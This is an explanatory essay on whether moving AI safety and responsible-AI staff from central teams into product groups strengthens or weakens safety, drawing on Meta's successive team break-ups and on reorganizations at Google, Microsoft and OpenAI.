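# Moving AI Safety Staff into Product Teams: Does It Strengthen Safety or Weaken It?

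## What changes when a central safety team is broken up

AI companies employ safety staff, whose main job is to find and reduce the harms their systems may cause. The term here includes staff whose employers call this work ethics or responsible AI. Many have worked in a central team, which serves the whole company and has its own head, budget and priorities. Since 2022, several large developers have broken up such teams or merged them with others, often placing the staff inside groups that build products, models or infrastructure. This practice is known as embedding. In November 2023, for example, Meta divided its Responsible AI team between generative AI and infrastructure and said the change would help it "better scale", according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*.

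Supporters of embedding safety specialists in product teams argue that specialists prevent more harm when they work beside the engineers who make design decisions. Critics answer that these specialists lose their independence, their time for long-term work and their power to stop a launch. Others think where specialists work matters less than their reporting line, the chain of managers who set their priorities, pay and promotion. These views are hard to judge without knowing what a given company actually changed, which the word "embedding" mostly doesn't specify.

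### What safety staff do before and after a release

Safety work begins with writing rules for what a model may help with and what it should refuse. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the Safeguards team writes these rules, influences how the company trains the model to follow them, and tests the result for harmful outputs. The team also enforces the rules while people use the model and looks for unforeseen kinds of misuse. For some of the tests, Anthropic brings in outside experts to probe how well the rules hold up on particular policy topics.

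Someone weighs the test results and decides whether a model can be released. According to Google (2026), a forum called Launch Review approves model releases at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and monitoring continues after launch.

Other safety staff study harms that may take years to appear. Anthropic's researchers look into AI systems that could do AI research on their own. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Google team of about 90 people has tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users.

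AI safety jobs need different things from a company. A person who builds a filter against dangerous requests needs the product engineers' code and attention. A launch reviewer needs to be able to refuse those engineers. Research on a distant harm needs money that a product manager with a deadline cannot redirect. A reorganization can therefore help one part of the work and damage another.

### Four ways to organize the work

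In a central team, one group handles safety from initial advice to enforcement. *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for people who deal with abuse on online platforms, describes this as the structure most large technology companies choose. Meta's Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, was an example until Meta disbanded it in September 2022.

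Embedding puts the specialists inside the product groups, and in TSPA's version they also report to the head of their business unit. Meta, for example, told Fortune (2023) that most members of its former Responsible Innovation team were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams.

A hub-and-spoke model combines a small central team that sets standards with embedded staff who apply them in each product group. At Microsoft, the hub is the Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses, and the spokes are "Responsible AI Champs" nominated from engineering and field teams. The champions advise on top of their full-time jobs, and Microsoft wants them to inform decision-makers "instead of policing". Because safety is not their main job, most of them are not safety staff in the strict sense. In a later account, Microsoft describes a more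 definite task for the champions, which is to review the impact assessments that teams write about their AI projects.

The three lines model divides risk work between those who build, those who oversee and challenge the builders, and those who audit both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI developers. A research lead would manage the risks of her own project, a risk team would question how well she does it, and an internal auditor would check both and report to the board. Schuett found no sign that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the model at the time, and no good study of whether it reduces risk in the industries that had. The model still helps show what changes when a central safety team is broken up. A central team that challenges the builders does second-line work, and putting its members under product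 managers moves them into the first line.

### Six things that can change

Embedding can alter six arrangements, and a company can alter any of them while leaving the others alone.

The first change is where people sit, which meetings they attend, and which code and test results they can open. TSPA describes a structure in which separate sub-teams serve a company's shopping site, cloud business and review service, but all answer to one head of trust and safety, so the specialists work close to the product while reporting to a manager outside it.

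Who manages safety staff is a separate matter, as a recent move at Google shows, although that team was moved away from the product's developers. In August 2026 the company announced internally that its 90-person AI responsibility team would leave DeepMind for global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, writes that Helen King, the DeepMind vice president for responsibility, assured people that the team's work, access to DeepMind, computing power and headcount would stay the same. If so, little beyond the management would change. Some staff doubted this and feared losing sight of what the Gemini developers were doing. A number asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves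 AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports internal worries about the team's independence.

Managers decide what counts as good work, so it matters whom safety staff report to. TSPA warns that specialists who report to a business unit have an incentive to go along with leaders who care only about growth and profit. To address the same concern, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises companies to keep the management of development separate from that of testing.

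The budget for safety work usually goes to whoever manages the staff, though it need not. It pays for salaries, outside experts and the computing time that large tests use. A company can also spread safety work across its groups without much of a budget for it. Microsoft's champs, for example, already have full-time jobs, so their own groups presumably pay for the hours they spend on safety.

What people work on can drift even if nobody tells them to change it. For example, a specialist who used to study how chatbots affect lonely users over many months might join a product group that has a release every three weeks and needs answers about the current one. She may well do more useful work than before, but she will probably do less long-term research.

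The fifth arrangement is launch authority, the recognised power to delay, change or stop a release. It often belongs to a committee or senior executives, with safety staff supplying the evidence. DeepMind has its Launch Review forum, and Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team takes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases. A company can break up a safety team and keep such a body. Whether the body works as well afterwards depends on who prepares its cases and whether they can bring it bad news without first asking a product manager.

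Finally, there may no longer be anyone who sees risks across products. TSPA gives the example of a company where each service builds its own tool for reporting abuse, and separate reviewers never talk to one another and may reach contradictory decisions. Microsoft's *Apply systems for AI governance* recommends a central inventory of where AI systems run, what they do and who owns them. Seeing risks across products matters more when several of them share one underlying model, since a flaw found in one is likely to exist in the rest.

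### One reviewer and three versions of the move

Suppose a company sells a chatbot, a coding assistant and a homework tutor, all running on the same language model. Ruth is a reviewer on its central safety team. She reports to the head of safety, and the company releases no product until the team has signed a review. Two weeks before a chatbot update, she finds that the new version gives unsafe drug doses to anyone who claims to be a nurse.

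If the company had changed only where Ruth sat, she would have been in the chatbot group's planning meetings for months. She would probably have heard early on that the group meant to relax the rules for medical workers, and she could have tested the idea before anyone built it. If the head of the chatbot group still wanted to launch, Ruth would withhold her signature and her own manager would back her. The head of safety would also warn the people who run the tutor. This arrangement gives the supporters of embedding nearly everything they ask for, and Ruth keeps all her authority, although she may grow reluctant to disappoint the people she now sits with.

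If she also reports to the head of the chatbot group, that person sets her priorities, pays her salary and writes her performance review. The signature rule still applies, so she can formally stop the update, but the person whose deadline she would delay also decides on her promotion. A conscientious product head might welcome the warning and have the fault repaired within days, faster than the head of safety could have arranged. A less conscientious one might ask why she raised it so late and give her other work next quarter. In either case, nobody is responsible any longer for telling the tutor group about the fault.

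In the last version, the company also abolishes the signed review. Ruth writes up the problem and sends it to the head of the chatbot group, who decides alone.

| | New seat only | New manager | New manager, review power abolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Ruth sits | Chatbot group | Chatbot group | Chatbot group |
| Who manages her | Head of safety | Head of the chatbot group | Head of the chatbot group |
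| Who pays for her | Safety budget | Chatbot budget | Chatbot budget |
| Who chooses her work | Head of safety | Head of the chatbot group | Head of the chatbot group |
| Can she stop a launch? | Yes, with her manager's support | Yes, against her manager's interest | No, she can only advise |
| Who sees risks across products? | Head of safety | Nobody, unless the company assigns the task | Nobody, unless the company assigns the task |

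The top row is the same in all three columns. With any of the three versions, the company could truthfully announce that it had moved its safety experts closer to the product, and readers could not tell from the announcement which version it had chosen.

### What companies claim and what they disclose

Companies explain these moves by claiming that safety will reach more of the work. Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) says a single team would not have met the company's objectives, so Microsoft placed senior leaders for responsible AI in each core business group and trained a network of champions. AI Magazine (2026) quotes the heads of Google's Trust & Safety and of DeepMind's responsibility work, who call their approach "fully embedded with our product development and research lifecycles".

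Companies mostly disclose where safety teams will sit in the organization. In a 2024 memo, *Building for our AI future*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that Responsible AI teams in the research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had moved to a central Trust and Safety group. Pichai expected clearer accountability at every level and said Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features, but he did not name anyone who could stop a launch. Two years later, when Google moved its responsibility team out of DeepMind, it said it was bringing such teams "closer together". A company can evidently cite closeness to justify moving a team toward the model builders or away from them, so the word alone is weak evidence of what a reorganization will do.

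Outsiders sometimes cannot establish even basic facts, such as whether a safety team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which measured catastrophic risks from the company's models, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The test in each case is therefore whether safety staff change more of what the company builds and releases after the move than they did before. To judge that, one would want to know which products they examined, what they found, what the company changed as a result, and whether it ever delayed a launch because of them. People could still disagree about a full record. An embedded specialist might improve forty small features and block no releases, while a central team might change very little but block one disastrous release. The specialist would have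 made more interventions, but preventing one severe harm could matter more than all of them.

### Embedding, layoffs and changes of priority

A company can cut jobs or change its priorities at the same time as it embeds its safety staff, which makes it easy to blame one decision for the effects of another. Layoffs are the easiest to distinguish from embedding, because the staff leave the company instead of joining product teams. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that in early 2023 Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service, and Google cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs. Meta laid off some members of its Responsible AI team earlier in 2023 and dispersed the rest that November, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. If the dispersed staff achieved less afterwards, the smaller headcount might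 be part of the reason.

Embedding can also be a way to cut costs, when a company keeps the specialists but drops the central team's budget and does not replace those who resign. The test is whether the product groups received funding and positions along with the staff.

When a company's priorities change, it may move safety staff as part of a plan that has little to do with them. In June 2022, Meta moved much of its AI work from a central organization into product teams, but it sent the Responsible AI team to its Social Impact group (Axios, *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts*). In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research, putting safety under a new research-and-safety vice president without necessarily moving anyone into a product group (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

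Companies give the same kind of reason for breaking up teams that don't work on safety. OpenAI broke up its standalone robotics team, moved the researchers to its core research group and the hardware staff to its applied division, and said it wanted to speed up robotics, according to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*. This makes it less likely that companies talk about integration merely as a cover for getting rid of safety staff. But a robotics engineer generally shares the goals of the larger group she joins, whereas part of a safety reviewer's job is to tell the group that it cannot launch yet. That may be harder once the group's head is her manager.

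## How Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, and the reason it gave

Meta moved its safety staff around for three years before it broke up the Responsible AI team in November 2023. The company, called Facebook until late 2021, had several safety groups. Civic Integrity dealt with elections and political violence, Responsible Innovation advised on the ethics of new products, and Responsible AI worked on the company's algorithms. Meta dispersed all three, and each time it said the work would continue elsewhere.

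| Date | Team | Reported size | Where the staff went | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Civic Integrity | About 300 | Central Integrity, a larger safety group | To expand the team's work |
| June 2022 | Responsible AI | Nearly 40 at its largest | Social Impact | None specific to this team |
| September 2022 | Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Mostly other roles at Meta | Teams for specific issues work better |
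| November 2023 | Responsible AI | About 25 | Generative AI and AI infrastructure | To bring staff closer to core products |

### Civic Integrity, December 2020

Facebook built up its Civic Integrity team after the 2016 US election, during which false political stories spread widely on the platform. The team worked on elections and on politically fragile countries such as Myanmar, and was at the centre of disputes over how to treat posts by politicians, including President Donald Trump. According to December 2020 memos seen by The Information, a technology news site, Facebook moved the whole team, roughly 300 people, into Central Integrity, a bigger organization under vice president Guy Rosen. The team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was on leave, and the site reported that he would probably look for a new role when he came back.

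Frances Haugen, a product manager on the Civic Integrity team, left Facebook in May 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal research. She recalled in CBS News' *Whistleblower* that the company had told staff, in effect, that the election had passed without riots and it could now do without the team. That was when she stopped trusting Facebook to spend what safety required. Rosen denied that the company had disbanded the team. He told TIME that Facebook had integrated it into a larger group so that methods developed for elections could help with other subjects, such as health. A spokesperson gave VICE News a similar explanation for *Facebook Whistleblower Says Company Chooses 'Profits Over Safety' All The Time*, saying the goal was "to expand what they do".

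Haugen and Rosen largely agree that Civic Integrity stopped existing as a unit with its own head and that its staff kept working for Facebook. They disagree about whether the work suffered, and there is a little evidence on that. *Facebook Election Backsliding*, a dossier by the campaign group Accountable Tech, quotes the New York Times as reporting that more than 300 people from across the company worked on the 2020 election, while about 60 later focused mainly on elections and others split their time. Accountable Tech calls this an 80% cut in core election staff. That is probably too strong, because it compares everyone who helped in 2020 with only those who later had elections as their main job. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that election work itself expanded. Rosen may have been right that the methods spread to other subjects, but that may have left less attention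 for elections.

A month after the reorganization, rioters who had partly organized on Facebook stormed the US Capitol. VICE News connected the two events. But Haugen told CBS News that Facebook had also switched off many of its temporary election safeguards after the vote, though Facebook replied that some had stayed on. If the platform was less well protected in January, the loss of those safeguards alone could explain it.

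In a 2022 conversation transcribed in Hendrix's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, Haugen recalled getting a new boss and spending months rebuilding her credibility in an unfamiliar part of the company. She also argued that a large organization changes only if its leaders pick a group to go first and protect it. In her view, Facebook withdrew that protection when it dissolved Civic Integrity. This is one critic's recollection, two years later. But she lost those months even though the staff had moved to another safety group, where no product manager was pressing her to go easy on a launch.

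### What Responsible AI could do at its height

The Responsible AI team began as a response to a scandal. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken personal data from tens of millions of Facebook accounts. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start a team that would examine how the company's algorithms affected society, according to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021). Quiñonero had built some of the first algorithms that Facebook used to target content at individual users. In 2020 his group merged with one working on data privacy and took the name Responsible AI.

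Hao expected the team to be working on misinformation and hate speech, but found it working mainly on AI bias, in which an algorithm treats groups of people differently, for example by showing certain job advertisements to white users and not to minorities. She inferred, partly from anonymous interviews, that Facebook favored work on bias because it helped the company avoid regulation without slowing its growth, whereas work on misinformation would have reduced the time people spent on the site. She also reported that engineers tested new models for ranking posts on a small fraction of users and discarded them if likes, comments and shares fell too far. This procedure had no obvious role for a team worried about a model's effect on public debate.

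Facebook's (2021) own description of the team, published three months after Hao's article, is also mostly about fairness. Responsible AI had built a tool called Fairness Flow that helped engineers check their models for some kinds of statistical bias, and a group of experts advised product teams that wanted help. The team had also devised a way to rate how well each product handled fairness. Product teams inside the AI organization were starting to put these ratings into their goals, and Facebook aimed "to eventually require similar goals" of every product team in the company. The team was developing an impact assessment for AI systems, which Facebook hoped would complement its existing launch reviews.

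In mid-2021 Responsible AI had tools, advice and a plan, but Facebook did not claim that the team could delay or stop a launch. The plan would still have given the team real influence on what Facebook built if every product team had been required to meet fairness goals that Responsible AI had designed.

### The move to Social Impact, June 2022

A year later Meta broke up its central AI organization. Jerome Pesenti, who ran it, had concluded that a central group struggled to integrate AI deeply enough into products. In a post by its new chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, Meta (2022) announced that the product groups would now own their AI systems. The teams that improved recommendations and advertising and the AI teams that worked to protect users moved to product engineering. A group working on augmented reality moved to the division that makes Meta's headsets, and the company's fundamental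 research lab joined that division's research arm.

Meta moved Responsible AI to Social Impact, which makes tools that help nonprofits use Meta's platforms, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. This was an odd choice, because it separated the people who checked recommendation and advertising systems for bias from the engineers who built those systems. The two groups had shared an organization, but the engineers were now in product engineering. Bosworth argued that central AI teams often fail to get their work into products, but he did not explain why this led him to put Responsible AI in Social Impact. If Meta already believed that responsible AI specialists should work close to core products, it passed up a good chance to put them there.

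The team also lost the executives who had backed it. Schroepfer, who had asked for it, had already handed over to Bosworth, and Pesenti left Meta that June. Bosworth set up a new leadership group, under the research director Joelle Pineau, to evaluate Meta's progress in AI across the whole company, but he announced no such group for responsible AI. So even after spreading out its AI work, Meta saw a need for someone to keep an overview, at least of its technical progress.

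### Responsible Innovation, September 2022

Margaret Stewart, a Facebook vice president, founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams find possible harms early. It ran workshops and office hours, worked with some teams for longer periods, and brought in outside academics, privacy specialists and users. In a blog post quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Dissolves the Team Designed to Protect Society from Facebook* (2022), Stewart compared the team to a general practitioner who tries to prevent illness. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the team advised Facebook's dating service not to let people filter matches by race.

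When Meta disbanded the team, a spokesperson told the Journal that the company remained committed to its goals. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that Meta planned to reassign most members but did not guarantee everyone a job. News outlets disagreed about whether Meta had explained its decision. GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* reported that Meta preferred teams for specific issues to one general team, while Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* reported that it had given no reason. Both accounts are defensible, because the spokesperson stated which structure Meta preferred but did not explain what had been wrong with the old one.

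Assigning teams to specific issues has advantages. People who work only on child safety, or only on elections, learn the subject thoroughly, and everyone knows whom to ask. But Stewart's comparison also suggests what Meta might lose. Patients go to a general practitioner because they do not yet know what is wrong with them, and a new product may likewise cause a harm that no existing team is responsible for.

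Meta was also under financial pressure. In July 2022 it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced that teams would shrink. In the same month that it disbanded Responsible Innovation, Meta was also centralizing other safety staff. It merged the team moderating advertisements with the one moderating users' posts, under Rosen, according to a memo obtained by Axios (*Scoop*, 2022). Two people told Axios that the aim was efficiency at a time of cost-cutting. Meta evidently did not believe that safety staff should generally be spread out, since it dispersed one team and merged two others within weeks. Saving money would explain both decisions at least as well as any theory of how safety work gets done.

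### Business Insider's report, October 2023

The best-known account of Responsible AI's decline is an article that Business Insider published a month before the break-up. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* summarizes its figures. The team started in 2020 with 30 people and grew to nearly 40, but had shrunk to an estimated 25 by the autumn of 2023, after job cuts that followed the move to Social Impact. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Benzinga reports them second-hand, in an article produced partly with AI tools. It is easier to believe that the team shrank, because other outlets also reported layoffs there that year.

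The article also described a change in the team's purpose. One employee described its new task as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti said the turn towards compliance began in 2022 with Esteban Arcaute, the team's engineering lead. He called it "reasonable" but acknowledged that not everyone had welcomed it.

Meta's own publications support this up to a point. Meta (2023), an account of the year's Responsible AI work signed by Arcaute, a deputy general counsel and two others, describes a system that Meta built under a settlement with the US Department of Justice. The system compares the age, gender and estimated race of the people who see a housing advertisement with those of the wider audience the advertiser chose, and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. Meta also reported plenty of work that no settlement seems to have required, including new datasets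 for measuring bias and a research project on whether people of different races have different experiences on Instagram.

Some of the staff evidently saw compliance work as a demotion, but the housing system changed how Meta delivered advertisements. Most of the team's advice cannot be shown to have had a comparable effect. A legal obligation can give safety staff power over products that their employer never gave them. But that power is limited to what the law requires, and in 2023 few laws addressed the wider effects of algorithms on society that the team had originally set out to study.

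Business Insider's sources complained of competing interests and a struggle for resources. The article called what remained after the restructuring a "shell of a team", a phrase repeated in ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*, and reported that the team had little autonomy and faced a great deal of bureaucracy. Even so, Responsible AI had published more than 20 system cards, which explain how the AI systems behind Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) puts the number at 22 in the past year. Some insiders thought the cards had taken too long. They help users understand why a certain post keeps appearing, but publishing an explanation of a system gives a team much less power than being able to change it.

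### The announcement of November 2023

On 18 November 2023, The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Most members would join the generative AI team, which Meta had formed that February, and others would go to AI infrastructure, which handles the computing systems that Meta's AI runs on. Reuters relayed the story before Meta had answered its questions.

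Meta replied the same day, and Kaur's updated Reuters report, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*, quotes or paraphrases most of the reply. Meta said it intended to bring the staff "closer to the development of core products and technologies", and that those who joined generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". It also said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI. Reuters now wrote that Meta was "dispersing" the members among groups where they would keep working to prevent harm from AI. According to The Decoder, Meta spokesman Jon Carvill told The Information much the same, including the point about scaling better.

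Meta's reason was plausible. It had begun offering generative AI tools to all its advertisers in October and had a new chatbot, Meta AI, so the generative AI team was making decisions that safety specialists would want to influence early. The move also reversed Meta's strange decision in 2022 to separate the specialists from AI development by sending them to Social Impact. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that there was "definitely some logic" in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, though he thought a company still needed separate oversight of risk, legal matters and compliance.

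Of the six things a company can change when it embeds safety staff, Meta's statement specified only where they would work. Meta did not disclose how many people went to each group, who would manage them, whether they would have their own budget, or whether they could review or delay a launch. The promise about "cross-Meta efforts" suggests that some company-wide work would continue, but the staff would "support" those efforts, and Meta did not say who would lead them.

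Meta also did not announce who would take over the team's existing work. For most of its existence, Responsible AI had worked on the algorithms that rank posts and deliver advertisements. Billions of people were still using those systems in November 2023, when most of the specialists were moving to a group that built chatbots and image generators. They may have kept some of the old work as part of cross-company efforts, or other teams may have taken it over. But specialists can't work closely on every product at once, and moving them to the newest ones may have left them less involved in the products with the most users.

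### Was there much authority left to lose?

One can read this sequence as the end of a team that never had much power. Hao found it confined to bias in early 2021. That same year, Facebook described a team that advised, measured and hoped to add to the launch reviews. According to ITPro's summary of the Business Insider article, the team was hamstrung from the start. On this reading, the specialists gave up little power in November 2023 and might even have gained some, because a colleague in the generative AI group could be harder to ignore than an adviser in Social Impact.

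Critics of Meta can argue that the company had done much to make the team less useful before it announced that the specialists would be more useful elsewhere. In 2021 the team was growing and expected to set fairness goals for every product group. Then Meta moved it away from the engineers, its backers left, Meta cut its staff, and the team turned to legal compliance.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of influence. The first account is more convincing about launch authority. There is no public sign that Responsible AI ever had the power to stop a release, so Meta probably didn't take that power away. The critics have better evidence about staff, senior support and breadth of work, although much of it comes from a single article. How much the team lost overall depends partly on whether the fairness goals were ever compulsory. If Meta had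 made them compulsory and later dropped them, the reorganizations destroyed something valuable. If they were still an aspiration when the team moved to Social Impact, Meta abandoned a promising plan, which is a smaller loss.

In either case, the break-up is a poor test of what happens when a company embeds a strong central team, because the about 25 people Meta moved had already been through a transfer, layoffs and a change of purpose. If they achieved more after the move, the improvement would be relative to a low starting point.

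## The argument that embedding strengthens safety

Meta's Responsible AI team could advise product groups, but there is no public sign that it could require them to follow its advice. Supporters of embedding see a lack of such authority as a common weakness of central teams, and they give four reasons for moving specialists into product teams. First, specialists can change a product during design, whereas a late reviewer can only reject it. Second, embedded specialists know the product and have access to its code and data. Third, the builders stop treating safety as another department's job. Fourth, safety work grows with the number of products, so the safety staff should grow too.

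One of these claims may hold at a company while another doesn't. Each also depends on managers behaving in a certain way, which supporters of embedding don't always state.

### Changing a design early

Suppose a chatbot group wants its bot to remember what users told it months ago. A safety specialist at the first planning meeting can suggest that the bot never store medical details, or that users be able to read and delete what it has stored. Both changes are easy to make while the feature is only a plan. If a reviewer first sees the feature two weeks before launch, the storage system has already been built and the launch date announced. By then it is too late to redesign the feature, so she can only reject it, ask for a warning label or let it through.

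There is evidence that safety work often starts too late. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews conducted in late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organizations. They included product managers, engineers and lawyers, but nobody who did only research. Twenty-one were based in the United States, and some were recruited through recommendations from earlier participants. A sample like this can show how the work goes wrong, but not how often that happens across the industry.

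Interviewees most often described organizations that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some tried to be heard by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. In several cases, volunteers looked for bias in models already headed for release, and only their results persuaded the company to create a full-time team. Some practitioners defended their work to their employers by arguing that addressing a risk before launch is much cheaper than repairing the product after it has hurt people and the company's reputation.

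These accounts support early involvement more than they support embedding. Of the 26 interviewees, 14 worked alone, and 11 did the work on top of their official jobs. The work often came late because nobody had the job of doing it sooner, and a properly staffed central team might have solved that problem too. Meta's Responsible Innovation team was central and still offered early advice, but product teams had to choose to attend its workshops. The real advantage supporters can claim is that an embedded specialist is already on the product team.

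Embedding helps a safety specialist only if managers invite her to the meetings where they make decisions and are free to act on her advice. A product head whose bonus depends on a launch date may listen and change nothing. To check whether embedding strengthens safety, a company could count the design changes that specialists asked for and got before the first working version, and compare that with the year before the move. If embedding works, the company should also see fewer serious faults at the final review, though a drop is very weak evidence if the company has abolished or weakened that review.

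### Product knowledge and the "last mile"

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made a related argument when he announced the break-up of the company's central AI organization in June 2022. He wrote that a central organization stops being enough when "the last mile proves to be too far" for the teams that build the products. The last mile here is the work of fitting a general tool to a particular product.

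Bosworth wanted product groups to adopt better AI of every kind, and he did not apply the argument to safety. According to Axios, Meta, Google and Microsoft all wanted to use AI throughout their companies, not just in research units.

The argument partly carries over to safety. To use a tool like Fairness Flow, which Responsible AI built to check Meta's models for bias, an engineer has to decide which groups of people to compare, find data about them, and judge how large a difference is acceptable in the product. Some of the practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that a lack of data on sensitive attributes made certain checks impossible. A central team may never learn why nobody uses its tool, even if the tool is excellent. A specialist who works on the product every day is more likely to know what data exists and what could substitute for the missing data.

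But safety tools often go unused because product groups have little incentive to adopt them, a problem Bosworth did not have to consider. A better recommendation system would bring a group more clicks, while ignoring a bias test doesn't hurt its figures and avoids a delay. Embedding helps a group that is willing to do safety work but doesn't know how, though it is much less clear that it helps with a group that would prefer not to know the result.

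Bosworth's plan also required product groups to invest in "a balanced portfolio" that supported existing systems and advanced the state of the art. He apparently expected that some groups would otherwise neglect the longer-term work. A similar requirement for safety might have each group reserve part of its specialists' time for problems beyond the next release. Meta announced no such requirement when it dispersed its Responsible AI team in 2023.

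*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* offers a more general theory of when to decentralize. While a technology is new, a central team makes it easier to share lessons, set standards and build common tools. As the technology matures, business units learn to manage it themselves and take in experienced developers. If safety work follows the same pattern, a company should embed the established work and keep the newer work in a central team. Checking an advertising system for bias is fairly established, so a product group could take it over. Testing whether a model could carry out dangerous research on its own is much newer, and the few people who know how to do it probably learn faster in one team.

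This second claim depends on product heads letting specialists see everything, including results that might embarrass the group. It would also fail if specialists lost touch with new methods because they no longer had colleagues in their field. The claim is fairly easy to test. A company could give an embedded specialist and an equally experienced outsider the same feature and number of hours, and see who finds more serious faults. It could also measure how long a group takes to repair a fault after someone reports it. If product knowledge matters as much as supporters think, embedded staff should do better on both measures.

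### Whose job is safety?

A separate safety department can make everyone else careless. Engineers may assume that the department will catch whatever they miss, and they may come to treat its staff as outsiders who cause delays. Both attitudes are harder to maintain when a safety specialist works alongside the engineers and the whole team is accountable for the product's harms.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed practitioners who had run into this problem. One said that raising a new concern kept leading to the question "Whose job is this?" A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team described poor communication between that team and the data scientist's managers, who did not welcome scrutiny. The changes that interviewees said had begun to help included spreading accountability across the teams that handle a product from start to finish, building it into the ordinary workflow,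 and having responsible AI roles inside product groups.

They also mentioned internal review boards and a way to take problems to senior management. They hoped product teams' targets would include responsible AI goals, and most imagined compulsory reviews and reports before the release of new features. The researchers also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that other considerations could not override. The workshop attracted people who already cared about the subject, so their support for a veto is unsurprising. Still, the practitioners who give embedding some of its best support mostly wanted it in addition to compulsory reviews.

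In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied what they call "ethics owners", the people responsible for getting a technology company to deal with ethical problems across its divisions. They interviewed 17 people from well-known companies, each with more than 1,000 employees and a substantial presence in California, and drew on their own observation of the industry. The ethics owners had trouble saying where in a company their work belonged. Some thought they should report to an executive who focuses on the company's internal work, such as the chief technical officer, and others to one who deals more with the outside world, such as the chief legal counsel.

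One senior research leader said that an ethics process must feel useful to the people it affects. If it is merely a roadblock, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to." This is a good argument for embedding, because a colleague who helps to improve the product will get more cooperation than a distant office that sends forms. It is also a good argument for compulsory reviews, because some safety work is a roadblock meant to stop people from doing something profitable and harmful, and friendliness won't make it useful to them.

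Shared responsibility also requires builders to recognize harm. Metcalf and colleagues found that companies often trusted engineers to judge the ethical stakes of their own products. Engineers know what a system can technically do, but that trust also left them free to dismiss a possible harm as unrealistic. One ethics owner at a social media platform saw it as part of his job to counter the assumption that product teams know best how to define and solve problems. Another interviewee said that people in "that invention business" easily look only at the good a product might do, and recommended that someone deliberately try to abuse it.

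The larger difficulty is what companies reward. An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that technology employees get ahead by bringing in revenue, launching products and keeping users engaged. Practitioners inside product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers leave, even though these measures may not fit it. If a company moves its specialists into product teams but keeps those measures, the specialists may start to think like the builders, when the aim was for the builders to think more like them.

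So the third claim holds only if managers promote people for preventing harm and don't punish a group for launching late because it found a problem. Its supporters should be able to show that engineers without a safety title report more faults than before and fix them without resisting. If the specialists still found nearly all the faults, that would count against the claim. Training courses and checklists are weaker evidence. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a finished checklist can make people think they have dealt with ethics for good.

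### Keeping up with the number of products

One argument for embedding is that it lets safety review grow with the company. If each review takes one person two weeks, a central team of ten can review 250 features in a year of 50 working weeks. If the company starts releasing 500 a year, it must hire ten more reviewers, halve the time spent on each feature, or make product groups wait. With embedding, each new product group would include its own safety specialist, so no queue would form. Software companies often give this reason for placing security specialists in development teams.

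But dividing Meta's 25 or so Responsible AI specialists among more groups does not increase their number. Someone has to hire more. A central head of safety can ask for more staff once a year, citing risks across the whole company. Embedding replaces that request with many smaller ones, each from a product head who could use the same position for another engineer. Some product heads will hire the specialist, but those who most need one may be the least likely to ask.

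The case for embedding also depends on how many separate systems a company runs. A social media company may run many algorithms, each with its own data and faults, so the safety work multiplies. A company whose products all run on one language model can do much of the work once, on the model itself. It still needs to examine what each product adds, since a homework tutor for children raises problems that a coding assistant does not. Merging safety with research, as OpenAI did in July 2026, may suit such a company better than moving all safety staff into product groups, because a model acquires many of its behaviors before any product group works on it.

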